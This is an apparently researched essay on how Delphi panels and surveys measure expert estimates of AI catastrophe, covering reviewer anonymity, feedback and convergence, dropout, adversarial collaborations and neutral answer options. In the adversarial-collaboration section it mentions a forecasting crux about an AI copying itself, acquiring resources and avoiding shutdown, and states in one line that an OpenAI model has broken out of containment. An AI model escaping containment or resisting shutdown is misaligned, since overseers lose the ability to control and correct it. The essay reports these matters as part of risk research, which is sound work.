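In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested anonymity among peer reviewers at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Three or four reviewers typically score each submitted paper, then discuss it in writing on a forum before the conference accepts or rejects it. The team randomly assigned papers and reviewers to two groups, with 289 reviewers in each. Reviewers of the same paper could see one another's names in one group but not in the other. The senior colleague overseeing each discussion could see the names in both groups, as Delphi organisers usually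 can.

To measure the influence of status, the team took the 484 papers with at least one senior reviewer (a professor or professional researcher) and one junior reviewer (a student or postdoc). It then checked whose score before the discussion was closest to the final decision.

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's score | 50% | 40% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's score | 25% | 29% |
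| Posts per paper by each senior reviewer | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Posts per paper by each junior reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "I felt comfortable expressing my own opinion" (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.85 |

In the remaining papers, senior and junior reviewers tied. Senior reviewers had a larger advantage when names were visible, as Dalkey would have predicted. If names made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). I think this is moderate evidence, because the team tested several outcomes. The named condition also happened to have more senior reviewers (63 percent, against 58 percent), which could account for part of the gap.

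The trial gives much less support to the idea that anonymity makes people speak freely. Reviewers reported feeling slightly less comfortable expressing their opinions when names were hidden. Only 132 reviewers answered that part of the survey, so the difference could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence of a benefit. Junior reviewers, the people anonymity is supposed to protect, posted about as often in either condition, while senior reviewers posted more when names were hidden. Rastogi and colleagues call this surprising, and the trial doesn't show why it happened. Perhaps senior people have more of a reputation to lose by being wrong in front of colleagues.

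On average, the reviewers and the senior colleagues still weakly preferred hidden names. When the team asked them what should guide a conference's policy on names, they ranked feeling safe to express opinions highest.

Misjudging a conference paper is not very embarrassing, so the trial may understate how much anonymity matters for more sensitive questions. Tourangeau and Yan's 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concludes that misreporting on topics such as drug use, abortion and sex is common and depends largely on the situation, including the survey's design and whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. The review reports that 30 to 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

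Researchers can check the drug users' answers against laboratory tests. Without such a check, the fact that people admit to more when they are anonymous does not show that they are telling the truth. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students in which complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of embarrassing attributes but consistently made the students' reports less accurate. The students also took less care over their answers. The researchers' explanation is that people who cannot be held to account have less reason to think about their answers, even though they also have less reason to lie.

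"Complete" anonymity means that nobody can connect an answer with a person. Most Delphi organisers can, so their panellists may take more care than the students did. For the same reason, panellists who don't trust the organisers may be less honest. Results from students describing themselves also may not apply to experts estimating the chance of a catastrophe, although both tasks take effort and are easy to do carelessly.

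Some people conceal things even on an anonymous questionnaire. Researchers have shown this for sexual orientation and for hostility to gay people, using a method in which nobody has to admit anything directly. Half the respondents see, for example, four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell who they were. If only 20 percent admit it when asked directly, roughly a third of the people it applies to are hiding it. The method would work for a statement such as "I think AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction", but it needs far more respondents than most Delphi panels have.

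### Do AI researchers hold back?

No study appears to have compared what AI researchers say about catastrophe under their own names with what they say anonymously. The available evidence is testimony and a few surveys on related questions.

The best-known testimony comes from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. Coxon warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). In a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but express fear to Coxon. Coxon also told the BBC that staff still at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI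 staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

Coxon was well placed to hear such conversations. But frightened people may be more likely to confide in a frightened colleague, and someone who has just resigned over a danger is not a neutral judge of how many others see it. The claim could be true of a dozen senior people or of most of them.

Some evidence also suggests that speaking up feels risky at work. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study in which 82 percent of AI workers kept quiet about safety, and attributes their silence to fear of damaging their reputations. But "AI workers" is a broader group than machine learning researchers, the concerns they withheld may have been about faulty products rather than catastrophic risk, and a meeting is much less private than a questionnaire.

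Other researchers have spoken openly while still employed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before Coxon, but that this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that lab staff were among those calling for limits that week.

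Working at an AI company does not silence everyone, but it may silence some people. Journalists can't quote those who say nothing, and those who do speak may be the ones with the least to fear. According to Zeteo, Coxon's thread prompted others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, or reporters may never have asked them before.

Which opinions are embarrassing can also change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In such a field, researchers who think the danger is negligible may be the ones who feel awkward saying so. They could feel even more awkward on a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom work for organisations that exist because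 the danger might be serious.

More candour would therefore not always mean higher estimates. An engineer at an AI company might say 5 percent in public and believe 20, while a researcher at a safety charity might do the opposite. Some people even suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to advertise how powerful their products are, and Coxon felt the need to add that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". It is unclear whether correcting the panel's 21.5 percent for a lack of candour would raise or lower it.

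## What happens when panellists see the group's answers?

In the second round, a panellist can see the other panellists' estimates and, in some studies, their reasons. She may revise her own estimate because she reads a convincing argument she hadn't considered. She may also raise it because most of the panel gave much higher estimates, and she trusts the other experts or dislikes being the odd one out.

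When a panellist's rating moves towards the others, the organisers can't tell from the rating alone whether a good argument persuaded the panellist or they just followed the majority. A good argument gives some panellists information they lacked, but following the majority adds no information, because the organisers already had everyone's ratings after round one.

### Halfway to the median

Suppose five panellists estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers show them the median, 5 percent, without any reasons, and each panellist moves their estimate halfway towards it.

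| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 0.1% | 2.55% |
| Panellist B | 1% | 3% |
| Panellist C | 5% | 5% |
| Panellist D | 20% | 12.5% |
| Panellist E | 50% | 27.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Highest minus lowest | 49.9 points | 25.0 points |

If every panellist moves a share *s* of the way towards the median *m*, an estimate *x* becomes *x* + *s*(*m* − *x*). The distance between any two estimates shrinks by the same share. The median stays where it was because nobody crosses it, and the mean moves a share *s* of the way towards it.

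The organisers could truthfully report that the disagreement halved and the average estimate fell by a third, even though nobody on this panel has learned anything about AI. If the organisers had planned to declare a consensus once the spread narrowed enough, they might now do so.

The mean fell because most of the first answers were low and a couple were very high, a common pattern in estimates of AI catastrophe. If the organisers had shown the mean instead, and everyone had moved halfway towards it, the mean would have stayed at 15.2 percent and the median would have doubled to 10.1 percent. The panel's result can therefore depend on which average the organisers show.

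Saeri and colleagues reported means. If the panellists who gave the highest estimates moved towards the rest of the panel, the final mean of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities would be lower than the first-round mean, even if no argument had persuaded anyone.

### Students, telephones and the pull of the median

Real panellists don't all move by the same share, and some may move towards the truth. Testing whether they do requires questions with known answers, which Dalkey used in experiments at RAND in 1968. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from an almanac, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds they usually saw only the median and the middle half of the group's answers.

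The answers converged a great deal and became slightly more accurate. In the main comparison, the group's median changed on 140 of 220 questions. It moved closer to the truth on 89 of those (about 64 percent) and further away on 51. In all eleven groups, the median improved at least as often as it got worse.

The median could only have improved in this way if some students' answers crossed it, because answers that just move towards the median leave it unchanged. Part of Dalkey's explanation, which he worked out for the group's average, was that students who kept their first answer ("holdouts") tended to be more accurate than those who changed it ("swingers").

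Suppose a panel is split equally between holdouts, who keep their answers, and swingers, who revise theirs. The true figure is 100, the holdouts' average is 120 and the swingers' is 200, so the group's average is 160. If the swingers move halfway to 160, their average becomes 180 and the group's becomes 150. The group is now closer to the truth, but only because the less accurate half revised their answers. If the true figure were 220, the same movement would take the group further from it.

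Feedback of this kind therefore helps when the panellists who keep their estimates are the ones who know most. That is plausible for a question about telephones in Africa, where a student with some relevant knowledge has less reason to change her answer than one who is guessing. It is much less clear for AI catastrophe, where a panellist may keep her estimate because she has studied the question for ten years, because she has defended that figure in public, or because the form was pre-filled with her old answer and she was in a hurry.

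Holdouts accounted for only part of the improvement. Dalkey compared two influences on how far students moved their answers: how far their first answers were from the median and how far they were from the truth. Both mattered, but he found the "pull of the median" much stronger. The students couldn't see the true answers, so the influence of the truth presumably reflects knowledge they hadn't fully used the first time.

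Dalkey also found that agreement became less informative after feedback. In the first round, groups whose answers were close together tended to be more accurate. In the second round, groups with the same spread had larger errors than before. He concluded that the answers had converged too much. A narrow range is better evidence of accuracy when the panellists haven't yet seen one another's answers, which is a good reason for a study of AI risk to publish the first-round ratings along with the final ones.

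Yaniv (2012) splits an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging several people's estimates reduces the random error, so the first-round average has already cancelled much of it. A panel that then simply moves towards its median looks more precise without being more accurate.

The size of the effect may depend on the units people think in. Dalkey's students' answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, in a pattern that suggested they were thinking in ratios. If the five panellists in the example moved halfway on a ratio scale, the one at 50 percent would drop to about 16 percent, and the mean would fall to 6.8 percent instead of 10.1.

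### Why some people barely move

Later work supports Dalkey's finding that a bare summary can influence people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment in which participants answered multiple-choice questions with definite right answers, and saw only a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The researchers still found substantial social influence. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review social psychology and also conclude that pressures towards consensus remain in Delphi. They add that a panellist's confidence may signal status and be a poor guide to expertise.

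An experiment by Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, points the other way. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering each question, participants saw between 6 and 18 other people's answers, with reasons. Two thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's own. The researchers could arrange this majority because they had collected the answers beforehand from 30 other people.

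Participants changed at most a little over one in ten of their answers. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so the exchange didn't improve accuracy overall. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

The task probably explains much of the difference from Dalkey's results. On a yes-or-no question, a person who goes from 90 percent sure to 60 percent sure still answers "yes". Participants also started out fairly confident, at 77 percent on average, while Dalkey's students were estimating quantities they had probably never thought about. Bolger and colleagues note that opinions tend to change substantially in real Delphi studies, and suggest that their task or participants may explain the difference.

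Experts on AI risk are somewhere between the two. Like the forecasters, they usually arrive with a considered opinion, but they can adjust a probability by a few points without admitting that they were wrong. Feedback may therefore have the most effect on panellists who hadn't thought much about the risk they are asked about.

### Numbers, reasons or both

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists three things organisers can feed back to panellists: individual estimates, summary statistics, or arguments. One way to stop panellists from following the majority is to show them only the arguments.

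In an experiment described in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016), Meijering and Tobi randomly assigned panellists to see reasons alone or reasons with summary statistics. Both groups changed their answers by about the same amount, but those who saw only reasons agreed less afterwards. This would be expected if statistics move everyone towards the same answer, while arguments move people towards different ones. A study that shows panellists summary statistics is therefore likely to report more agreement, whether or not they understand the subject any better.

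Sharing panellists' reasons may not make a panel more accurate. Dalkey asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half to explain them, and sent a summary of the explanations to their group. Groups that received these summaries were no more accurate than a control group that saw only the numbers. But the experiment was small, and a student's argument about how many telephones Africa had in 1965 probably contained little that other students could use. Reasons may help more on an AI panel, where a virologist may know something about engineered viruses that nobody else there does.

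Panellists sometimes change their answers for reasons other than the group's numbers or arguments. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* reports 2,298 reasons given by patients and health professionals in three Delphi surveys, who were asked to explain any change that moved a score across a threshold of importance. The most common reason was having had time to reflect (482), followed by "vicarious thinking" (424), which roughly means considering the matter from someone else's position.

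These are people's own accounts, and few would say that they copied the majority. Still, the answers suggest that some of the apparent effect of feedback may come from answering the question a second time. Measuring this requires a comparison group that answers twice without seeing any feedback in between, which Saeri and colleagues did not have.

### Whose answers should a panellist see?

Organisers also have to decide whose answers to show panellists. Brookes and colleagues studied this in three randomised trials, each within a Delphi study on a different kind of surgery. Patients and health professionals rated items, such as possible outcomes of an operation, from 1 to 9 by how essential they were. In the second round, half the participants saw a summary of only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw a separate summary for each group.

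In most groups, people changed about half of their ratings, and the type of feedback they saw made little difference to that number. But it did affect which items patients and professionals agreed to keep or drop.

| Surgery | Agreement after seeing own group | Agreement after seeing both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

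In the first round of the colorectal study, patients gave the item "passing blood" an average rating of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79 percent of patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55 percent of those who also saw the professionals' lower rating. The second group seem to have deferred to doctors, or perhaps inferred that doctors know something about the symptom that patients don't.

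Other items don't fit this explanation. Professionals rated the removal of lymph nodes more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' rating were less likely to call it essential than those who didn't (56 percent versus 74 percent). Each half of that trial had only about 40 patients, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Nobody can check which outcomes are really essential, so greater agreement between the groups doesn't show that their answers improved.

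The design would still suit a panel on AI risk well. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical research, warns that one pooled summary hides differences between groups. If a panel has 40 governance specialists and 10 machine learning researchers, the pooled median will mostly reflect the specialists' answers, and a machine learning researcher who moves towards it may be moving away from the views of her own field.

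Organisers could randomly show half the panellists the machine learning researchers' median and the other half the specialists' median. Both figures would be genuine, so this would require no deception. Both halves would see the same arguments, so if ratings followed whichever median people saw, the organisers would know that the numbers were influencing the ratings.

### When dissenters leave

A panel can also appear to converge because some members stop answering. If the panellist at 50 percent in the five-person example skips the second questionnaire and the others keep their first estimates, the median falls from 5 to 3 percent and the mean from 15.2 to 6.5 percent.

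Some research supports Linstone and Turoff's warning about discouraged dissenters. Brookes and colleagues cite Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005), *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures*, for evidence that people with minority opinions are more likely to drop out, and that people with more expertise change their opinions less between rounds. Together, these tendencies could leave a panel in which experts from the majority keep their views and less expert members move towards them.

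People also leave for other reasons. In the surgical studies, about a tenth to a quarter of each group didn't return the second questionnaire, and in the oesophageal cancer study 19 patients had died or become too ill to continue. An AI researcher may drop out because of a conference deadline.

Organisers can check for this problem by comparing the first-round ratings of panellists who left with those of panellists who stayed. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 panellists didn't finish all three rounds. For example, if the 214 who finished gave a risk an average of 20 percent and the other 58 would have given it 10, dropping the 58 would raise the panel's average from about 18 percent to 20. That error is modest but larger than some of the differences between neighbouring risks in the study's ranking by probability.

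### Four months of argument about extinction

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of how feedback affects experts' views on AI risk. The best evidence on whether those views change comes from two projects that kept people who disagreed in contact for much longer than a Delphi study does.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

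Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament remained far apart, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe, defined in the tournament as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent.

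This is surprising if one thinks of the participants as ideal reasoners. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. Each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise their own until the two matched. The theorem's weak point in practice is the assumption of shared priors.

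Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, particularly on questions about a future so distant that they would never be confronted with the answer. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

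The second observation suggests that these participants misjudged how widely others shared their views. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100, even if she looked for evidence without bias.

There may also be simpler reasons why the gap between the groups didn't close. AI was one subject among many, and one participant reported that engagement fell during the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments about extinction from AI. Another participant didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers. The tournament was large enough to show that the disagreement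 wasn't limited to a few people, but it couldn't show whether a more serious discussion would have resolved it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. For the eleven "concerned" participants, the organisers chose people they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

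An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The study of 272 experts set a far lower threshold for a catastrophe, at a million deaths.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes", questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. Most of the sceptics also attended sessions with outside AI risk experts.

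| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. In ratios, the concerned median began at 250 times the sceptical one and ended at about 167 times. (Estimates as small as some of the sceptics' may also depend on the format of the question, which the tournament tested separately.)

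Little of even this mild convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. One participant went from 60 percent to 30, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a question closer to the core argument, which was how often other species died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

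The two ranges also never overlapped, so if the organisers had treated all 22 people as one panel, the median would have been halfway between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's. It would have fallen from 3.5 to 2.2 percent, a drop of more than a third that depended on just two people's estimates. A Delphi summary reporting that median would have given both camps a figure to move towards that hardly anyone in either believed.

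### Why they didn't converge

The two sides in the collaboration probably did not simply misunderstand each other. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Concerned participants knew, for example, that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without understanding it well. But a Delphi panellist who reads a paragraph of anonymous comments is unlikely to understand opposing views any better.

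The concerned participants and the sceptics both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They differed on what would happen next, and when. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, to a set of severe outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing.

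Much of the remaining gap seems to come from different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Two careful people with these priors could exchange every argument they have and still disagree without either being irrational. The difference in priors seems to explain the gap at least as well as the search for confirming evidence does, though neither project rules out that both contributed.

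Evidence from the next few years was unlikely to narrow the disagreement much. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, and the concerned would be reassured if there were none by then. The researchers estimated the question's value by combining how likely participants thought each answer was with how far it would move them. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

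That figure describes what people in 2023 expected to learn. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory did, and an OpenAI model has since broken out of its containment. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether events have changed their views, which the debate could not do.

The study's organisers picked participants because they disagreed strongly, and people who represent a camp in a debate may feel less free to leave it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the domain experts in the concerned group. The study also had no comparison group that gave two estimates eight weeks apart without discussion. The results therefore show how little some committed people moved, and can't be used to predict what a typical Delphi panel of AI researchers would do.

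Small changes of mind may be normal in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but often developed a more detailed view of the problem.

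Another crux, and one of the most informative questions for both camps, was whether participants' own friends and colleagues would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is more likely because people would see a change of mind among those whose reasoning they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though they might also just defer to their peers. Either way, it matters whose opinion has changed, and panellists can't learn from a pooled median whether the people who moved are ones they trust.

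## What does an agreement scale without a neutral option measure?

Some organisers ask whether people agree with a statement without offering a neutral answer. On such a forced-choice scale, someone who is torn has to choose agreement or disagreement, and the published total counts her together with people who are certain.

The best-known result of this kind on AI risk comes from the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, in which 36 percent of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as a nuclear war. The respondents were researchers who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science behind machine translation and chatbots, not specialists in AI risk. The metasurvey was a one-off survey, but Delphi organisers use agreement scales too.

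### Four answers and three ways out

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) aimed the survey in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* at people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and counted 6,323 of them. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 qualified, or about 5 percent of the target group. US residents were overrepresented, making up 58 percent of respondents compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association.

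The team collected the answers in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and does not appear to have run a later edition. The figures show what some researchers thought in 2022 and are a poor guide to opinion today.

Each question was a statement with four possible answers, "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". The team left out a neutral answer because it wanted respondents to consider which side they were on. The instructions told people to choose a "weakly" answer even if they leaned only slightly one way. Anyone who could not choose could instead answer "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say".

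Of the respondents who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century that is "at least as bad as an all-out ...". For each statement, fewer than 20 percent of the 327 respondents opted out, so between 29 and 36 percent of all respondents agreed or weakly agreed with this one.

The 36 percent also combines firm and weak agreement. On another statement, 30 percent agreed that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half within ten years, but more than three quarters of them chose "weakly agree", and only 7 percent of respondents chose "agree". Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) warn in the conference version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that their totals probably include many people who don't hold the opinion strongly.

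Respondents also predicted what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges of 20 percentage points. For the catastrophe statement, the average prediction was 37 percent, almost exactly right. They were much less accurate on the statement that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, predicting 47 percent agreement when the actual figure was 17 percent.

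The accurate prediction is weak evidence against the idea that many of these researchers were privately worried about catastrophe but thought they were alone. If that were so, the average prediction should have been well below the true figure. But an average can be accurate even when individual guesses are poor, and across the whole survey individual predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest errors.

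Michael and colleagues also mention a rule for finding the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it, which is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule doesn't help here because agreement was 36 percent and the prediction was 37 percent, which are nearly the same.

### Where the people in the middle go

Suppose 100 experts rate a statement on a scale with a neutral option. Forty agree, 25 are neutral and 35 disagree. The organisers then remove the neutral option, and the 75 who took a side keep their answers. Which side has the majority now depends on which way the 25 neutral experts lean.

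| | Neutral option offered | Forced choice, 15 of 25 lean towards agreement | Forced choice, 5 of 25 lean towards agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 40% | 55% | 45% |
| Neutral | 25% | | |
| Disagree | 35% | 45% | 55% |

Based on the middle column, a newspaper could report that most experts agree. With the neutral option, it would have to report that 40 percent agree, although nobody's opinion has changed. If *A* percent agree, *N* percent are neutral and a share *p* of the neutral people lean towards agreement, a forced choice produces *A* + *pN* percent agreement. In this example, that could be anything from 40 to 65 percent, depending on *p*.

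People who choose a neutral option may lean very differently from those who take a side. In the example, 40 of the 75 experts who took a side agreed, so removing the neutral option would put agreement at 53 percent only if the neutral experts split the same way. The website Clearer Thinking asked people whether the United States spends too much or too little on defence. With a neutral option, 27.2 percent chose "too much" and 30.0 percent "too little". Without it, the figures were 39.1 and 60.9 percent, so the lead for "too little" grew from 3 points to 22. If the people who saw the two versions were otherwise alike, about 72 percent of those in the middle moved to "too little", compared with 52 percent among people who took a side when they could have stayed neutral.

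Older experiments differ on how common this is. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis and colleagues, 2014) reviews several that randomly assigned people a question with or without a middle option. Schuman and Presser found in 1981 that the middle option drew people from both sides about equally, which left the balance between the sides almost unchanged. Kalton, Roberts and Holt in 1980 and Bishop in 1987 found that it did affect the balance, though not in a consistent direction. Researchers therefore cannot convert a forced-choice result into the result a scale with a midpoint would have given, or the reverse, without asking the people in the middle.

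### What a neutral answer means

Those experiments could not show why people chose the middle option. Some may have had an opinion but not wanted to make the effort to work it out. Others may have been neutral or had no opinion.

Sturgis and colleagues therefore asked people what they meant by "neither". In 2008, interviewers asked each of about 3,100 people in Britain one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh the dangers, and followed up with anyone who gave a "neither" answer. Only 16, 13 and 25 percent of them, depending on the question, said they had an opinion that was right in the middle. Some gave other reasons in their own words, and once the researchers had sorted these, between three quarters and nine tenths of the "neither" answers turned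 out to mean that the person had no opinion.

Among people without an opinion, those who chose "neither" tended to report more interest in politics or science than those who said "don't know". The researchers argue that this is because interested people feel they ought to have an opinion and are embarrassed to admit they don't. A machine learning researcher invited to a Delphi study as an expert on AI catastrophe may well feel the same way.

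Adding "don't know" to the list of answers did not fix this. The team asked a new sample two of the questions again and showed half the respondents a "don't know" option. On the Commission question, the option raised the share of "don't know" answers by 7 percentage points, but the increase came entirely from people who would otherwise have given a positive or negative answer, so the share choosing "neither" stayed the same.

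Neutral answers would probably be less likely to hide a lack of opinion among AI researchers answering about AI. Sturgis and colleagues chose subjects that most people rarely think about so that they would find enough people without opinions. But neutral answers can be hard to interpret on familiar subjects too. Kowalski and Perrin (2024), in *I have to pick a percentage now*, used 20 in-depth interviews from an American election study to examine what people mean by moderate answers, and found that respondents gave distinct meanings to "neither" and to the middle of the scale. A panellist who gives a statement about AI catastrophe a 4 out of 7 may have weighed the evidence and found it balanced, or may have no idea.

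### Guessing, and the pull towards 50 percent

Most pollsters follow advice not to offer a "don't know" option. The advice comes largely from Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, who analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. The least educated respondents were the most likely to choose a no-opinion answer. The researchers concluded that offering the option encourages people to skip the work of forming an answer, and that it reduces the number of responses without improving the quality of the rest.

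Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, think this advice is wrong for subjects people know little about. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Later in the survey, they repeated three of the questions and gave the option only to the other half. One respondent, who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax, complained that the same question appeared a few pages later without that option, and wanted the second answer treated as "forced and therefore invalid".

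If respondents with no opinion guess at random, they push the result towards 50 percent. Suppose 30 percent of the people with an opinion agree with a statement, and a fifth of all respondents have no opinion and flip a coin. The survey will then show 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 percent agreement.

Elkjær and Wlezien found that the "don't know" option changed the estimates on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points, and mattered most for poorly informed people and obscure subjects. People who had the option were also more confident in the answers they did give. Some people without an opinion use a rule of thumb, such as distrust of new technology, instead of guessing at random. This could push the result in either direction.

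Guessing should have been less of a problem in the metasurvey, because respondents who felt uninformed could say so. But if a fifth of those who took a side had still guessed at random, a result of 36 percent agreement would mean that about 32.5 percent of the others agreed.

### The case for forcing a choice, and the case against

The evidence on neutral answers gives forced choice its strongest support. If most people who tick "neither" mean "no opinion", a scale that omits it and offers a clearly labelled way to opt out produces cleaner data. The metasurvey did this well, with separate options for people who felt uninformed and people who rejected the question. Few respondents used either option, which suggests that most could say which way they leaned. Two-sided answers also helped with the predictions, since it is easier to guess how many colleagues will agree than how their answers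 will spread over a scale with a middle.

Forced choice can also help with international panels. Si and Cullen (1998), in *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias*, found that respondents from different cultures differed in how readily they chose the midpoint, and that their East Asian respondents' answers spread out more when the scale had no midpoint. On a scale with a midpoint, an apparent difference of opinion between countries could therefore partly be a difference in how readily people choose the midpoint.

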